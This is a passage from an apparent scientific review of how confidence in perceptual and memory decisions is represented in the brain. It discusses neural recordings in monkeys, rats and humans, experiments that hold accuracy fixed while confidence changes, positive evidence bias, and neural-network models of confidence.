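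They are cautious about claiming causation, because a change in attention could alter V1 activity and separately alter the monkey's willingness to look at the high-confidence target. They argue that such a factor would have to match both the choice and the confidence report in quite a complicated way, but they don't rule it out. Walker and colleagues raise the same concern about decoded uncertainty in general. In an earlier recording from monkey V1 that they review, decoded uncertainty helped to explain decisions in a task where the best choice depended on uncertainty. That experiment could hold the image constant, which rules out image features as an explanation but not fluctuations in attention.

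### Uncertainty in memory

After a stimulus disappears, its image can't cause moment-to-moment differences in confidence, but the brain still has to hold the information somewhere. In *Joint representation of working memory and uncertainty in human cortex*, Li, Sprague and colleagues (2021) asked people in a scanner to remember a location and decoded a probability distribution over locations from their brain activity while they remembered it. People reported the location with an eye movement, then reported their uncertainty about it with an arc much like the one in Honig and colleagues' colour experiment.

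The average of the decoded distribution predicted which location people would report, including their errors. In several areas along the route from visual to parietal cortex, the spread of the distribution predicted how uncertain people said they were. The same areas carried both the memory and information about its precision, which supports the view that uncertainty in short-term memory is part of the memory rather than a separate label the brain attaches to it. However, the code-driven approach measures uncertainty only where it can also decode the memory, so it could hardly have produced a different result.

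For long-term memory, the most direct evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in people. Rutishauser, Ye and colleagues (2015), in *Representation of retrieval confidence by single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, recorded 1,065 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala of neurosurgical patients. The patients looked at pictures, said whether they had seen each one before, and rated how sure they were. Some neurons responded differently to old and new pictures, and the difference was larger when the patient was sure. Other neurons responded to what a picture showed, such as a category of object, and their activity didn't vary with memory strength.

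Recording from these neurons measured a signal that varies with the strength of a memory, which Koriat's behavioural work couldn't do. Rutishauser and colleagues also showed that the signal contained enough information for a simple model to produce both the decision and the confidence rating. But the patients may have based their ratings on cues, such as how quickly a picture felt familiar. If a strong signal makes recognition feel quick, ratings based on that feeling would also correlate with the neurons' activity. So the recordings establish that people have an internal signal they could read, but not how directly they read it.

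### Neurons that follow the decision

Neurons in some areas further from the senses reflect the decision itself. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. On some trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkey could opt out of the judgement for a small, certain reward.

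Each recorded neuron fired more when the evidence favoured one direction and less when it favoured the other. Before the monkey opted out of deciding, firing tended to be at an intermediate level. For example, a neuron that fired at 40 spikes per second before one choice and 10 before the other might fire at about 25 before an opt-out. One signal could therefore guide both the choice and the decision to opt out, as in the first-order account.

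When the monkeys could opt out but chose not to, they were more accurate than when they had no such option, even with equally strong motion. They must therefore have used something that varied between trials of the same difficulty, rather than just declining trials that looked difficult. The usual doubt about opt-out tasks remains, because intermediate firing might mean either that the monkey had made a choice with little confidence or that it hadn't made a choice at all.

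In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) recorded neurons in rats after each choice. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours, went to one side or the other depending on which was stronger, and waited to find out whether they had earned a reward. During the wait, the firing of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, depended on both the mixture and whether the choice was correct. Because the firing differed between correct and wrong choices for the same mixture, it couldn't have reflected only how difficult the mixture was to judge.

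The firing followed the folded X-pattern, which many rules besides the Bayesian one produce. The firing could also reflect expected reward, which rises and falls with the rat's confidence in this task. Walker and colleagues list expected reward among the quantities that researchers can confuse with uncertainty.

Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, tested these neurons more thoroughly in rats that made some decisions about odours and others about sounds. The activity of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex varied with confidence in both kinds of decision. It also predicted how long the rat would wait for its reward on that trial and how the outcome would influence later choices. Of the recordings discussed here, these come closest to meeting all four criteria.

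Even these results don't fully separate confidence from expected reward, because a signal of expected reward would also be the same for odours and sounds and make the rat wait longer. They also don't show that waiting depends on the neurons, and inactivating the area is a better test of that.

### Separating reliable evidence from a good decision

In *Distinct encoding of decision confidence in human medial prefrontal cortex*, Bang and Fleming (2018) asked whether the human brain has a signal for confidence that differs from its signals for the quality of the evidence. In a task with moving dots, they independently varied the strength of the motion and how far its direction lay from the boundary between the two answers.

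For example, suppose a person's estimate of the motion's direction has a noise of 10 degrees when the motion is strong and 20 degrees when it is weak. The true direction is either 10 or 20 degrees from the boundary. The expected accuracy in the four conditions would be as follows:

| | 10 degrees from boundary | 20 degrees from boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Strong motion | 84% | 98% |
| Weak motion | 69% | 84% |

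A signal for the reliability of the evidence should differ between the rows but not within them. A signal for confidence should be equal in the two conditions with 84% accuracy, even though the evidence is twice as noisy in one of them. An experiment that varied only motion strength couldn't distinguish the two signals.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, tracked expected performance and was also related to subjective confidence, across trials and across people. If the brain represents confidence separately from the precision of the evidence, activity in a region that represents one may not reliably indicate the other.

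Geurts and colleagues decoded uncertainty from visual cortex and used it to search the rest of the brain for a link to reported confidence. Activity in the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and prefrontal cortex was related to both. Walker and colleagues recommend combining decoding with this kind of search because it can find regions that carry information about uncertainty without representing orientation.

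Activity in these regions was still related to reported confidence after Geurts and colleagues had controlled for the decoded uncertainty. This could mean that the regions do more than pass visual uncertainty on to the confidence report, and also add something else, such as a tendency to be cautious. Measurement noise could equally explain the result, because a decoder that captures only a small part of a person's visual uncertainty can't remove the rest from the analysis.

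### When confidence signals appear

If confidence is based on the evidence behind a choice, the brain should carry a signal for it by the time the person chooses. Gherman and Philiastides looked for such a signal in *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* (2018) by recording scalp electrical activity (EEG) and MRI at the same time. Twenty-four people judged whether dots moved left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The difficulty stayed the same throughout, and people were right 75% of the time.

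Their confidence still varied, and the details of the display don't seem to explain it. People saw the same sequence of displays in two blocks, but their ratings in the two blocks were almost uncorrelated (0.02). A classifier trained to separate high-confidence from low-confidence trials worked best about 0.7 seconds after the dots appeared, while people responded after about 1 second on average. Gherman and Philiastides had left trials with medium ratings out of the training, and the classifier's output for these fell between its outputs for the other two groups. The order was the same among correct answers alone, so the classifier wasn't merely detecting accuracy.

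They also tested whether attention could explain the variation. The signal's strength on each trial hardly depended on its strength over the previous five, whereas slow drifts in attention would have linked them. It also did not differ with the power of alpha waves before the stimulus, which other researchers have linked to attention. These checks make a simple lapse of attention a less likely explanation, though neither would detect a brief lapse that began after the dots appeared.

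The strength of the EEG signal correlated from trial to trial with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. An analysis based on people's ratings alone didn't pick out this region. Gherman and Philiastides suggest that the region represents an early form of confidence, which other regions may use when the person makes a considered judgement. If so, people's ratings may differ from the confidence they had when they chose.

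Recordings from monkeys also suggest that confidence forms along with the choice. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, compared two models of monkeys' behaviour. The model in which the monkey processed choice and confidence in parallel fitted well, but the one in which it settled the choice before accumulating further evidence for confidence didn't. Neurons in LIP, the area that Kiani and Shadlen had studied, showed signals for choice and confidence that changed together with almost no delay.

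*Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (2021) found a different pattern in people. The task presented evidence over a long period, and people tended to commit to an answer before it ended. EEG activity over the motor cortex revealed this early commitment. After they committed, the brain's representation of the evidence for the choice weakened, but a separate representation, associated with confidence, continued to follow the new evidence. Its likely sources were in the superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortex.

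These findings don't necessarily conflict. The monkeys reported choice and confidence together, so they had no reason to keep evaluating a decision after making it. People in the longer task could use the remaining time to check their answers, as post-decision accounts predict. It is therefore fairer to compare activity recorded during the stimulus with the monkeys' reports than with these people's ratings.

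### Decodable is not the same as used

Most of these studies identify a region by showing that its activity predicts confidence. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) show that this test may do little to single out particular regions. They divided the cortex into 200 regions and analysed scans of 50 people who had each judged, on about 700 trials, whether a cloud contained more red or blue dots. For each person and region, they trained a simple linear model to predict confidence from the region's average activity and tested it on trials not used in training.

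When Nakuci and colleagues pooled the results in the usual way, only 7 of 200 brain regions (3.5%) predicted confidence. When they examined people one at a time, 145 regions (72.5%) predicted it in at least one person, after a correction for testing 50 people. Chance alone should produce about 10 such regions. Without the correction the figure was 99.5%, but that means very little, because a region that carried no information would still have a 92% chance of passing a 5% test in at least one of 50 people. Under the strictest correction, for all 10,000 combinations of person and region, 53 regions remained.

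A second dataset, with 36 people and confidence ratings on only half of the trials, gave weaker results in the same direction. Three regions predicted confidence in the group analysis, and 94 did so in at least one person after correction for the number of people.

A region typically predicted confidence in only a few people, so these figures don't mean that most of any one person's cortex predicts their confidence. In 15% of the regions, after correction for the number of people, higher activity went with higher confidence in at least one person and with lower confidence in at least one other. Averaging over people cancels these opposite effects, which partly explains why the group analysis found so few regions.

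One response is that people's brains compute confidence in different places. Nakuci and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that different regions may be able to perform the same computation. But the regions that predict confidence need not compute it, or even contribute to it. Confident decisions are usually faster, and Nakuci and colleagues could predict response times from 90% of regions under the equivalent correction, more than they could use to predict confidence. Activity that depends on speed or alertness will therefore also help to predict confidence. And if someone becomes tired during an hour in the scanner, their ratings and the activity of many regions may slowly change together.

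The most consistent activity was in regions involved in touch and movement. Nakuci and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence is associated with signals about action, which would fit the second-order account. But people gave their ratings by pressing buttons, so some of this activity may reflect which button they were about to press.

The same caution applies to the more targeted studies, though not equally. V1, like the retina, is bound to contain information relevant to confidence. The finding that V1 activity predicts different reports about identical stimuli is more informative, because it links the reports to variation inside the brain. This could still be because noise in V1 influences the report, because something such as attention influences both, or because later areas send signals back to V1 once a decision has begun to form. Experiments that hold accuracy constant while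 confidence changes, such as those of Peters and colleagues (2017) and Odegaard and colleagues (2018), can separate signals for confidence from signals for accuracy, but they don't show the direction of influence either.

Decoding accuracy doesn't establish whether a brain region contributes to confidence ratings, and it can even be higher for a region that doesn't. Suppose a region supplies the brain's estimate of uncertainty, and the final rating also depends on an equal amount of unrelated variation, such as shifts in the confidence criterion. Even a perfect recording from that region would correlate with the rating at only about 0.7. A region that received a copy of the finished rating would predict it perfectly, even though silencing that region would leave the rating unchanged.

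## Experiments in which confidence changes and accuracy does not

Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together, so brain activity that follows one tends to follow the other. To separate them, researchers look for two conditions in which people are equally accurate but more confident in one than in the other. Many of these experiments rely on positive evidence bias, the extra weight that people give to evidence for their choice.

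Suppose a person has to say which of two patches is brighter. In one condition, the evidence averages 3 for the correct patch and 1 for the other. In a second condition, it averages 5 and 3. The evidence for each patch has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Because the average difference is 2 in both conditions, someone who picks the patch with more evidence will be right 76% of the time in each. If their confidence depends only on the difference, it will also be the same. If it depends only on the evidence for the chosen patch, it will be higher in the second condition, because that evidence is 2 units higher on average.

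Higher confidence in the second condition would contradict exclusive dependence, since the noise and the distance from the boundary between the answers are the same in both conditions. A person who counted only supporting evidence and ignored the noise would also fail the weaker standard of tracking, because more noise would make them more confident. Someone who only gave supporting evidence too much weight could still meet that standard by lowering their confidence when the evidence is noisy.

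### Evidence for and against a choice

In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) looked for the bias in random fluctuations of the stimulus. In their first experiment, 19 people watched moving dots for 0.7 seconds, said whether the dots moved up or down, and rated their confidence. On each trial, the strength of the upward or downward motion varied slightly at random from what was intended. The researchers averaged these fluctuations over trials that ended in the same kind of response, a method called reverse correlation, to see which fluctuations had influenced choices and which had influenced confidence.

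Choices depended about equally on extra motion in the chosen direction and reduced motion in the other, while confidence depended mainly on extra motion in the chosen direction. Motion detectably influenced confidence for only about the first 0.26 seconds of the display, compared with 0.73 seconds for choices.

The evidence for the asymmetry in confidence was not strong in this experiment, since the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (t = 1.84). The upward and downward signals were also partly correlated, because the number of dots was fixed. Zylberberg and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which five people compared two patches of flickering bars whose brightness varied independently. The asymmetry appeared again and was significant on a two-tailed test.

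Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* that the bias seems to affect confidence but not choices partly because of how it is measured. Someone who looked only at the left patch might answer "left" when it was bright and "right" when it was dim. The chosen patch would then be brighter than average on "left" trials, and the unchosen patch would be dimmer than average on "right" trials. Averaged over both kinds of trial, the chosen and unchosen patches would seem to influence the choice equally, although this person ignored the right patch completely. The method can't reveal a bias in the choice itself, because evidence counts as "for" or "against" a choice only once the choice has been made.

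This criticism doesn't apply to confidence ratings, which people give about a choice they have made. Mazor and colleagues replicated the bias in confidence and pointed out that it is equivalent to being more confident when both patches are brighter. For example, if confidence is twice the evidence for the choice minus the evidence against it, then it equals half the sum of the two plus 1.5 times their difference. In the standard model, only the difference is informative about which patch is brighter.

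### Equal accuracy by design

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, made people more confident without making them more accurate. They raised the strength of the evidence while keeping its ratio to the noise or the opposing evidence the same. In one of their experiments, however, the manipulation also affected accuracy when the task was difficult.

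In *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016) repeated the manipulation with 15 people. A grating tilted left or right appeared for 33 milliseconds under a layer of random black and white pixels. In one condition, the researchers halved the contrast of both the grating and the pixels. People were more confident when both contrasts were high (p = 0.008), but their d′ didn't differ detectably between conditions (p = 0.36). The Bayes factor was 0.11, so the data were about nine times as probable if d′ didn't differ as if it differed roughly as it did in Koizumi and colleagues' difficult condition.

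People responded slightly faster to the high-contrast images (877 milliseconds versus 908). This could explain some of the extra confidence if people treat speed as a sign of being right, as Kiani and colleagues' experiment with moving dots suggests. Seven seconds later, people remembered the high-contrast gratings no better than the others, so the extra confidence didn't seem to come from a better internal image.

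Halving the contrast of everything shrinks the average difference in evidence between the two options, whereas that difference is the same for 3 versus 1 as for 5 versus 3. Suppose the evidence averages 4 for one option and 0 for the other, with a noise of 4, and that halving the contrast halves all three numbers. Accuracy stays the same, but the average difference falls from 4 to 2, so someone who weighs both sides equally but ignores the noise will also be less confident with the faint image. Samaha and colleagues' result therefore rules out confidence that depends only on the probability of being correct, but it doesn't establish that people neglect evidence against their choice.

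A related experiment gives stronger evidence because it found a difference in metacognitive sensitivity, which a change in the confidence criterion can't explain. In *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation between performance and metacognitive sensitivity* (2016), Maniscalco, Peters and Lau asked people to distinguish stimulus A, whose contrast was fixed, from stimulus B, whose contrast varied. Suppose stimulus A produces average evidence of 1 for the answer "A" and 0 for "B", while stimulus B produces 0 for "A" and either 1 or 2 for "B", depending on its contrast. The noise in each kind of evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and the person chooses the answer with more evidence. The table shows the average value of two possible confidence signals when the person answers "A".

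| Basis of confidence | Correct answers | Errors when B is weak | Errors when B is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for A alone | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Evidence for A minus evidence for B | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

A strong B makes people more accurate overall. But when they do mistake a strong B for A, the evidence for A must have been unusually high to exceed the evidence for B. People who base their confidence only on the evidence for A will therefore be about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers. If they instead use the difference between the evidence for A and the evidence for B, errors become easier to recognise as B gets stronger. When people answered "A", their meta-d′ fell as their d′ rose, as expected if their confidence depended only on the evidence for A.

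### Evidence in the brain

People might neglect opposing evidence because it never reaches the parts of the brain that compute confidence, or because those parts make little use of it. Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, investigated this by recording brain activity in six epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. The patients judged whether degraded images showed faces or houses and pressed one of four buttons to report both their choice and whether their confidence was high or low. Their choices were right 81% of the time.

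The researchers trained a decoder to tell from the recordings whether a patient was looking at a face or a house. They then used it to score how face-like and how house-like the activity was on each trial. The difference between the two scores predicted patients' choices better than the score for the chosen category alone, but it did not predict their confidence detectably better, as if evidence for the other category did not affect confidence.

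Mazor and colleagues note that nobody can use evidence for "the chosen option" to make the choice, so the result for choices is less informative than it looks. The result for confidence could also mean that the recordings were too noisy to show an improvement. Peters and colleagues therefore estimated how well an ideal readout of the recorded activity could predict confidence, given how well the activity predicted choices. The actual prediction was significantly worse. However, a confidence criterion that shifted from trial to trial would also worsen the prediction, even in someone who weighed the evidence for both options equally.

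Finally, they compared two simulated observers. The one that used only supporting evidence predicted confidence better in 72.8% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. This favours the bias only modestly, and there were only six patients. The patients' confidence did vary with their brain activity, so a weak readout is still plausible, but the relevant activity may not reflect the balance of evidence that determines the choice.

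Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, tested two monkeys in conditions matched for accuracy. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes opt out for a small, certain reward. The researchers recorded from the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that helps control eye movements and takes part in decisions.

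In the first task, accuracy and confidence varied together, as in most earlier studies. A decoder could predict the monkey's choice more accurately when the monkey had declined the chance to opt out than when it had never had the chance. Kiani and Shadlen had found a similar pattern in LIP, part of the parietal cortex. In the second task, the dots produced equal d′ in two conditions, but the monkeys opted out more often in one of them. The decoder performed about equally well in both. Odegaard and colleagues conclude that the colliculus carries "optimal confidence", a signal that follows accuracy, but probably not the "subjective confidence" that determines whether the monkey opts out.

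The conclusion depends on what the decoder could detect. If one group of neurons carries evidence for left and another for right, a decoder for choices mostly compares the two groups. It would treat activity levels of 3 and 1 the same as 5 and 3, even though total activity is twice as high in the second case. Confidence could depend on information that this comparison discards. Boundy-Singer and colleagues found this problem in recordings from monkey visual cortex. Their choice decoder's output did not correlate with confidence, but other decoders could predict confidence from the same neurons.

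An analysis of individual neurons reduces this concern. Grimaldi (2018) reports in *Superior colliculus signals decisions rather than confidence* that only a few neurons in the colliculus had a distinct confidence signal in a task that separated confidence from accuracy. Other areas may still supply the signal. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex* that, shortly before the monkey reported its choice, LIP neurons carried information about whether the choice was correct. This information could produce several known features of human confidence. But Odegaard and colleagues call information about correctness "optimal confidence", so the finding doesn't show that LIP activity would track opt-outs when accuracy is equal.

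*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) proposes how neurons could produce the bias. Neurons that favour one option inhibit those that favour the other, but some neurons receive less of this inhibition than others. The less a neuron is inhibited, the more its firing reflects the amount of evidence for its own option rather than the difference between the two. Confidence would show the bias if it relied mainly on the less inhibited neurons. An exploratory analysis of existing recordings from the colliculus gave preliminary evidence that neurons there vary in this way, but it doesn't show that confidence depends on the less inhibited ones.

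### Masking

Researchers can also match accuracy without changing the balance of evidence. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a second shape, called a mask, that made the first hard to see. People identified the first shape equally well at two delays between shape and mask, but they were more likely to say they had seen it, rather than guessed, at the longer delay. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex was also higher at the longer delay.

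Saying that one saw a shape isn't quite the same as being confident that one identified it correctly. The mask may also have disrupted vision differently at the two delays, leaving people with different information that was equally useful for the choice. The experiment shows that reports of seeing can change while accuracy stays the same. But because internal uncertainty may have changed too, it doesn't show whether these reports track uncertainty.

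### Attention

Attention offers a more direct test of whether confidence tracks internal uncertainty, because paying less attention makes a person's information less precise. In *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception*, Rahnev and colleagues (2011) made unattended stimuli stronger to compensate, so that d′ was about the same with and without attention. People were still more likely to report seeing the unattended stimuli, and they gave them higher visibility ratings.

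A fixed criterion could explain this. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 when people attend, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 when they don't. With a decision boundary at 0, accuracy is 84% in both cases. If people report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 units from the boundary, they will do so on 31% of attended trials and 64% of unattended ones. Their confidence would be higher when their information was less precise, so it would not even track this source of uncertainty.

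Denison, Adler and colleagues (2018), in *Humans incorporate attention-dependent uncertainty into perceptual decisions and confidence*, object that tasks of this kind can't distinguish a fixed criterion with changing noise from a changing criterion with fixed noise, because the units of internal evidence are arbitrary. The same 31% and 64% could come from evidence that averages 1 with a noise of 1 in both cases, if the person lowered their criterion from 1.5 to 0.75 for unattended stimuli.

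Denison and colleagues instead used Adler and Ma's task, in which people judge whether a grating's tilt comes from a narrow or a wide category, and the best boundary between the two depends on the noise in a person's vision. Twelve people saw four gratings at once. Beforehand, a cue directed their attention to one location or to all four, and a second cue later marked the grating to judge. When the first cue had marked a single location, the second usually marked the same one, but sometimes a different one.

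People were less accurate and less confident about the gratings they hadn't attended to. They also moved the boundary between the categories outwards by an average of 7.5 degrees, as they should if they were allowing for poorer information. A Bayesian model predicted their responses better than a model with fixed boundaries, by 102 points on cross-validation (95% interval 45 to 167). The simpler quadratic model did even better, as it had in Adler and Ma's study.

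These results support tracking. People's choices changed as well as their ratings, so they probably didn't just learn to give lower ratings after misleading cues. But they knew where they had been told to attend, so they could have adjusted their choices and confidence using a general belief that unattended things look less clear, without sensing how precise their information was on that trial. The two studies also used different tasks, so people may use fixed criteria when they look for faint signals and flexible ones when they assign clearly visible gratings to categories.

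Other experiments suggest that attention does not always affect confidence in the same way. *Selective Attention Increases Choice Certainty in Human Decision Making* (Zizlsperger, Sauvigny and Haarmeier, 2012) found that attention raised people's certainty about moving dots more than it raised their accuracy, roughly the reverse of what a fixed criterion would suggest. In *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* (Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2019), people saw two target letters in a rapid stream. When both letters fell within the same brief burst of attention, people were markedly underconfident about the second, as though they didn't realise that it had also benefited. People thus seem to adjust their confidence for attention, but often by the wrong amount.

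### Variable displays

People sometimes overreact to poor information. In *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016) asked people to judge the average orientation in displays where the range of orientations extended between 6 and 24 degrees on either side of the average, depending on the display. The researchers adjusted the task to keep accuracy at about 70%, but people were still less confident when the range was wide.

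Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, report a similar effect in seven datasets in which people judged whether eight coloured shapes were red or blue on average. Two conditions were about equally difficult. In one, the average colour was close to the boundary between red and blue but the shapes had similar colours. Accuracy was 81%, and confidence was 4.85 on a six-point scale. In the other, the average was further from the boundary but the colours varied more. Accuracy was 82%, and confidence was 4.67. The difference in confidence is small, but the difference in accuracy can't explain it, because confidence was lower in the condition with higher accuracy.

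In Samaha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were more confident when there was more noise. This may be because stronger pixel noise came with a stronger grating, while a wide range of colours or orientations mainly makes a display look inconsistent. When people judge these variable displays, their confidence depends on the quality of the evidence more than the probability of being correct would justify. But people can see the variability, so these experiments don't show that they can sense noise inside their own visual system.

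### Would an ideal observer show the bias?

Whether positive evidence bias is a mistake depends on what people can assume about the stimuli. In the two-patch example, total evidence is uninformative only if the person already knows how strong the stimulus is. Suppose they think its strength is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the other patch adds nothing on average, and each patch's evidence has noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the evidence is 3 for one patch and 1 for the other, there is a 51% chance that the stimulus is strong, and the person should be 75% confident. If the evidence is 5 and 3, the chance of a strong stimulus rises to 82%, and confidence should rise to 83%. The difference is still 2, but it is more reliable when the stimulus is strong.

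Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, found the bias in artificial neural networks that had no built-in rule about supporting evidence. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits or small photographs of objects while the contrast and noise of the images varied. They trained a second output in each network, for confidence, to predict whether the network's answer was correct. They trained other networks to judge the tilt of gratings, with a small reward for opting out.

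In one test, the researchers then raised the contrast and noise of an image together. In the other, they overlaid two images, such as a 4 and a 6, and raised the contrast of both. In both tests, the networks were more confident (or opted out less) when contrast was high, though their accuracy was the same. The networks also reproduced the pattern in Maniscalco, Peters and Lau's experiment, in which d′ rises while meta-d′ falls.

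Webb and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict its own accuracy had learned a crude shortcut. They used another network to compress each image into two numbers, then calculated the confidence of an ideal observer who knew how these numbers were distributed in the training images. The ideal observer had the same biases as the trained network. Variation in the training images' contrast was a major cause of these biases. When all the training images had the same contrast, the directions of the distributions for two classes differed by only 11 degrees, compared with 51 when contrast varied. Changing the training images also changed the networks' biases as this explanation predicts.

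This is a serious challenge to the view that the bias shows a defect in human confidence. People who have seen things at many levels of contrast all their lives would be right to treat strong evidence as a sign of good viewing conditions, and would go wrong mainly in experiments that break this connection. On this account, confidence reports still track an estimate of uncertainty, as in the CASANDRE model, but the estimate is misleading for unusual stimuli, so confidence still doesn't depend only on the actual uncertainty. The networks show that a system could acquire the bias this way by learning from experience, but not that people did. Researchers could test the explanation in people by checking whether long practice at a single contrast weakens their bias.

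Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, derive the bias without varying contrast. They suggest that people consider more possibilities than the two the experimenter offers. Asked whether a digit is a 4 or a 6, a person may also register how much it looks like a 0 or a 9. Suppose there are k possibilities, all equally likely beforehand. Let x_a be the evidence for the chosen one and μ the average evidence that a stimulus produces for its own category, with a noise of 1. Bayesian confidence is then

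$$c = \frac{e^{\mu x_a}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\mu x_j}}$$

With μ = 1 and only two options, confidence is 88% whether the evidence for them is 3 and 1 or 5 and 3. If there are eight more options, each with evidence of 0, confidence falls to 65% in the first case and 84% in the second. Adding 2 to both numbers keeps the difference between the two main options the same but makes the other eight much less plausible. In the first case with all ten options, a small change in the evidence for the chosen option affects confidence almost four times as much as the same change in the evidence for its main rival.

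The bias becomes "detection-like" because the person judges which of two categories the image fits better, but also partly judges whether it contains anything that fits the chosen category. Kozyra and colleagues tested this idea by training Webb and colleagues' network on two to ten digits. The bias grew with the number of digits, even though test accuracy was held at 55%.

But a person who knows that only two answers are possible should ignore the other eight, and in the example would then be 88% confident both times. Including them doesn't affect which of the two the person picks, but in Kozyra and colleagues' simulations it made confidence worse at separating correct choices from errors. A calculation that includes all ten answers is therefore optimal only for someone who doesn't fully accept the experimenter's description of the task. People may find it hard to exclude answers that their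 visual system processes automatically, but no experiment has yet shown that the number of answers a person considers changes the size of their bias.

Sepulveda and colleagues (2020) found that the bias reversed when people had to choose the lower-valued of two items, so that confidence depended more on how low the chosen item's value was. This favours an explanation based on the person's goal, because a bias that came only from a fixed asymmetry in how the brain represents strong and weak stimuli shouldn't reverse as soon as the instructions change. Kozyra and colleagues argue that Webb and colleagues' networks would need retraining to reverse the bias.

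Mazor and colleagues show that limited attention can also produce the bias in an otherwise ideal observer. They simulated an observer that mostly looked at whichever patch seemed more likely to be the target. It saw little of the patch it would reject, so fluctuations there hardly affected its confidence. Another simulated observer showed the bias because its sensory noise grew with signal strength. Both observers used the same evidence for choice and confidence, and both correctly calculated their probability of being right.

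However, these observers failed to predict what people did when they had to say whether a target was present at all. In that task, brightness in any patch should count in favour of "present". Yet people were more confident that a bright patch was present when one of the patches was unusually dark. None of the four models that Mazor and colleagues tested could explain this, and people with a strong bias in one task didn't tend to have a strong bias in the other. So even if an ideal observer can account for positive evidence bias, people also weigh evidence in ways that these observers would not.

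### When evidence against the choice matters more

The bias reverses in some ordinary decisions. Boldt and colleagues analysed 82,118 trials from 176 people in nine datasets in which participants averaged the colours of eight shapes. They ranked the shapes in each display from bluest to reddest and measured how strongly the colour at each rank influenced confidence. When the average was red, confidence depended most on the bluest shapes and much less on how red the reddest ones were.

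They explain this with a rule that also describes people's choices. Each colour has a value C, which is 0 at the boundary, negative for blue and positive for red. Its contribution to the decision is

$$E = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-C/d}}$$

where a smaller d makes the curve steeper around the boundary. If d is 0.1, changing a colour from −0.05 to 0.05 raises its contribution by 0.49, whereas changing it from 0.3 to 0.4 raises it by only 0.06. In a display that is red on average, the bluest shapes are usually the closest to the boundary, so changes in their colour matter most. Some of the shapes that Boldt and colleagues count as conflicting with the choice are in fact slightly on its side of the boundary, which suggests that closeness to the boundary matters more than conflict does.

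In a preregistered experiment, 32 people judged the same purple displays in two contexts. In one, they had to tell purple from blue, and in the other, purple from red, so the boundary lay on a different side of purple each time. Moving the boundary changed how the colours affected confidence.

A model in which confidence used only supporting evidence also fitted the nine datasets worse than the model with the curve, so people don't follow a general rule of neglecting evidence against their choice. The bias may appear mainly when the two options have separate sources of evidence, such as two patches or two directions of motion, rather than when all the evidence lies on one scale. In the colour task, the same distortion explains both choices and confidence, so the results fit a first-order account with an imperfect signal.

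## Brain stimulation, inactivation and lesion studies

When brain activity varies with confidence, something else, such as attention, might be changing both. Switching the activity on or off at random rules this out, because attention can't have caused the switching. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* applied the same logic to activity within individual regions. It compared how activity in two visual areas related to monkeys' choices before and after silencing local neurons, to separate signals that contribute to a choice from signals that merely accompany it.

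If silencing a region lowers an animal's confidence but not its accuracy, the region must affect a step in producing the confidence report that isn't required for the choice. That step could be estimating uncertainty, but it could also be applying a confidence criterion, weighing a risk or tolerating the wait for a reward. A fall in metacognitive sensitivity is more informative than a fall in average confidence. If accuracy falls as well, the region may supply evidence used for both choice and confidence.

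### Adding evidence with an electrode

In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) stimulated the middle temporal area (MT) and its neighbour MST, where neurons respond to visual motion. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current can activate mostly neurons that favour one direction, such as rightward. Earlier experiments had shown that such stimulation makes monkeys choose the favoured direction more often and more quickly.

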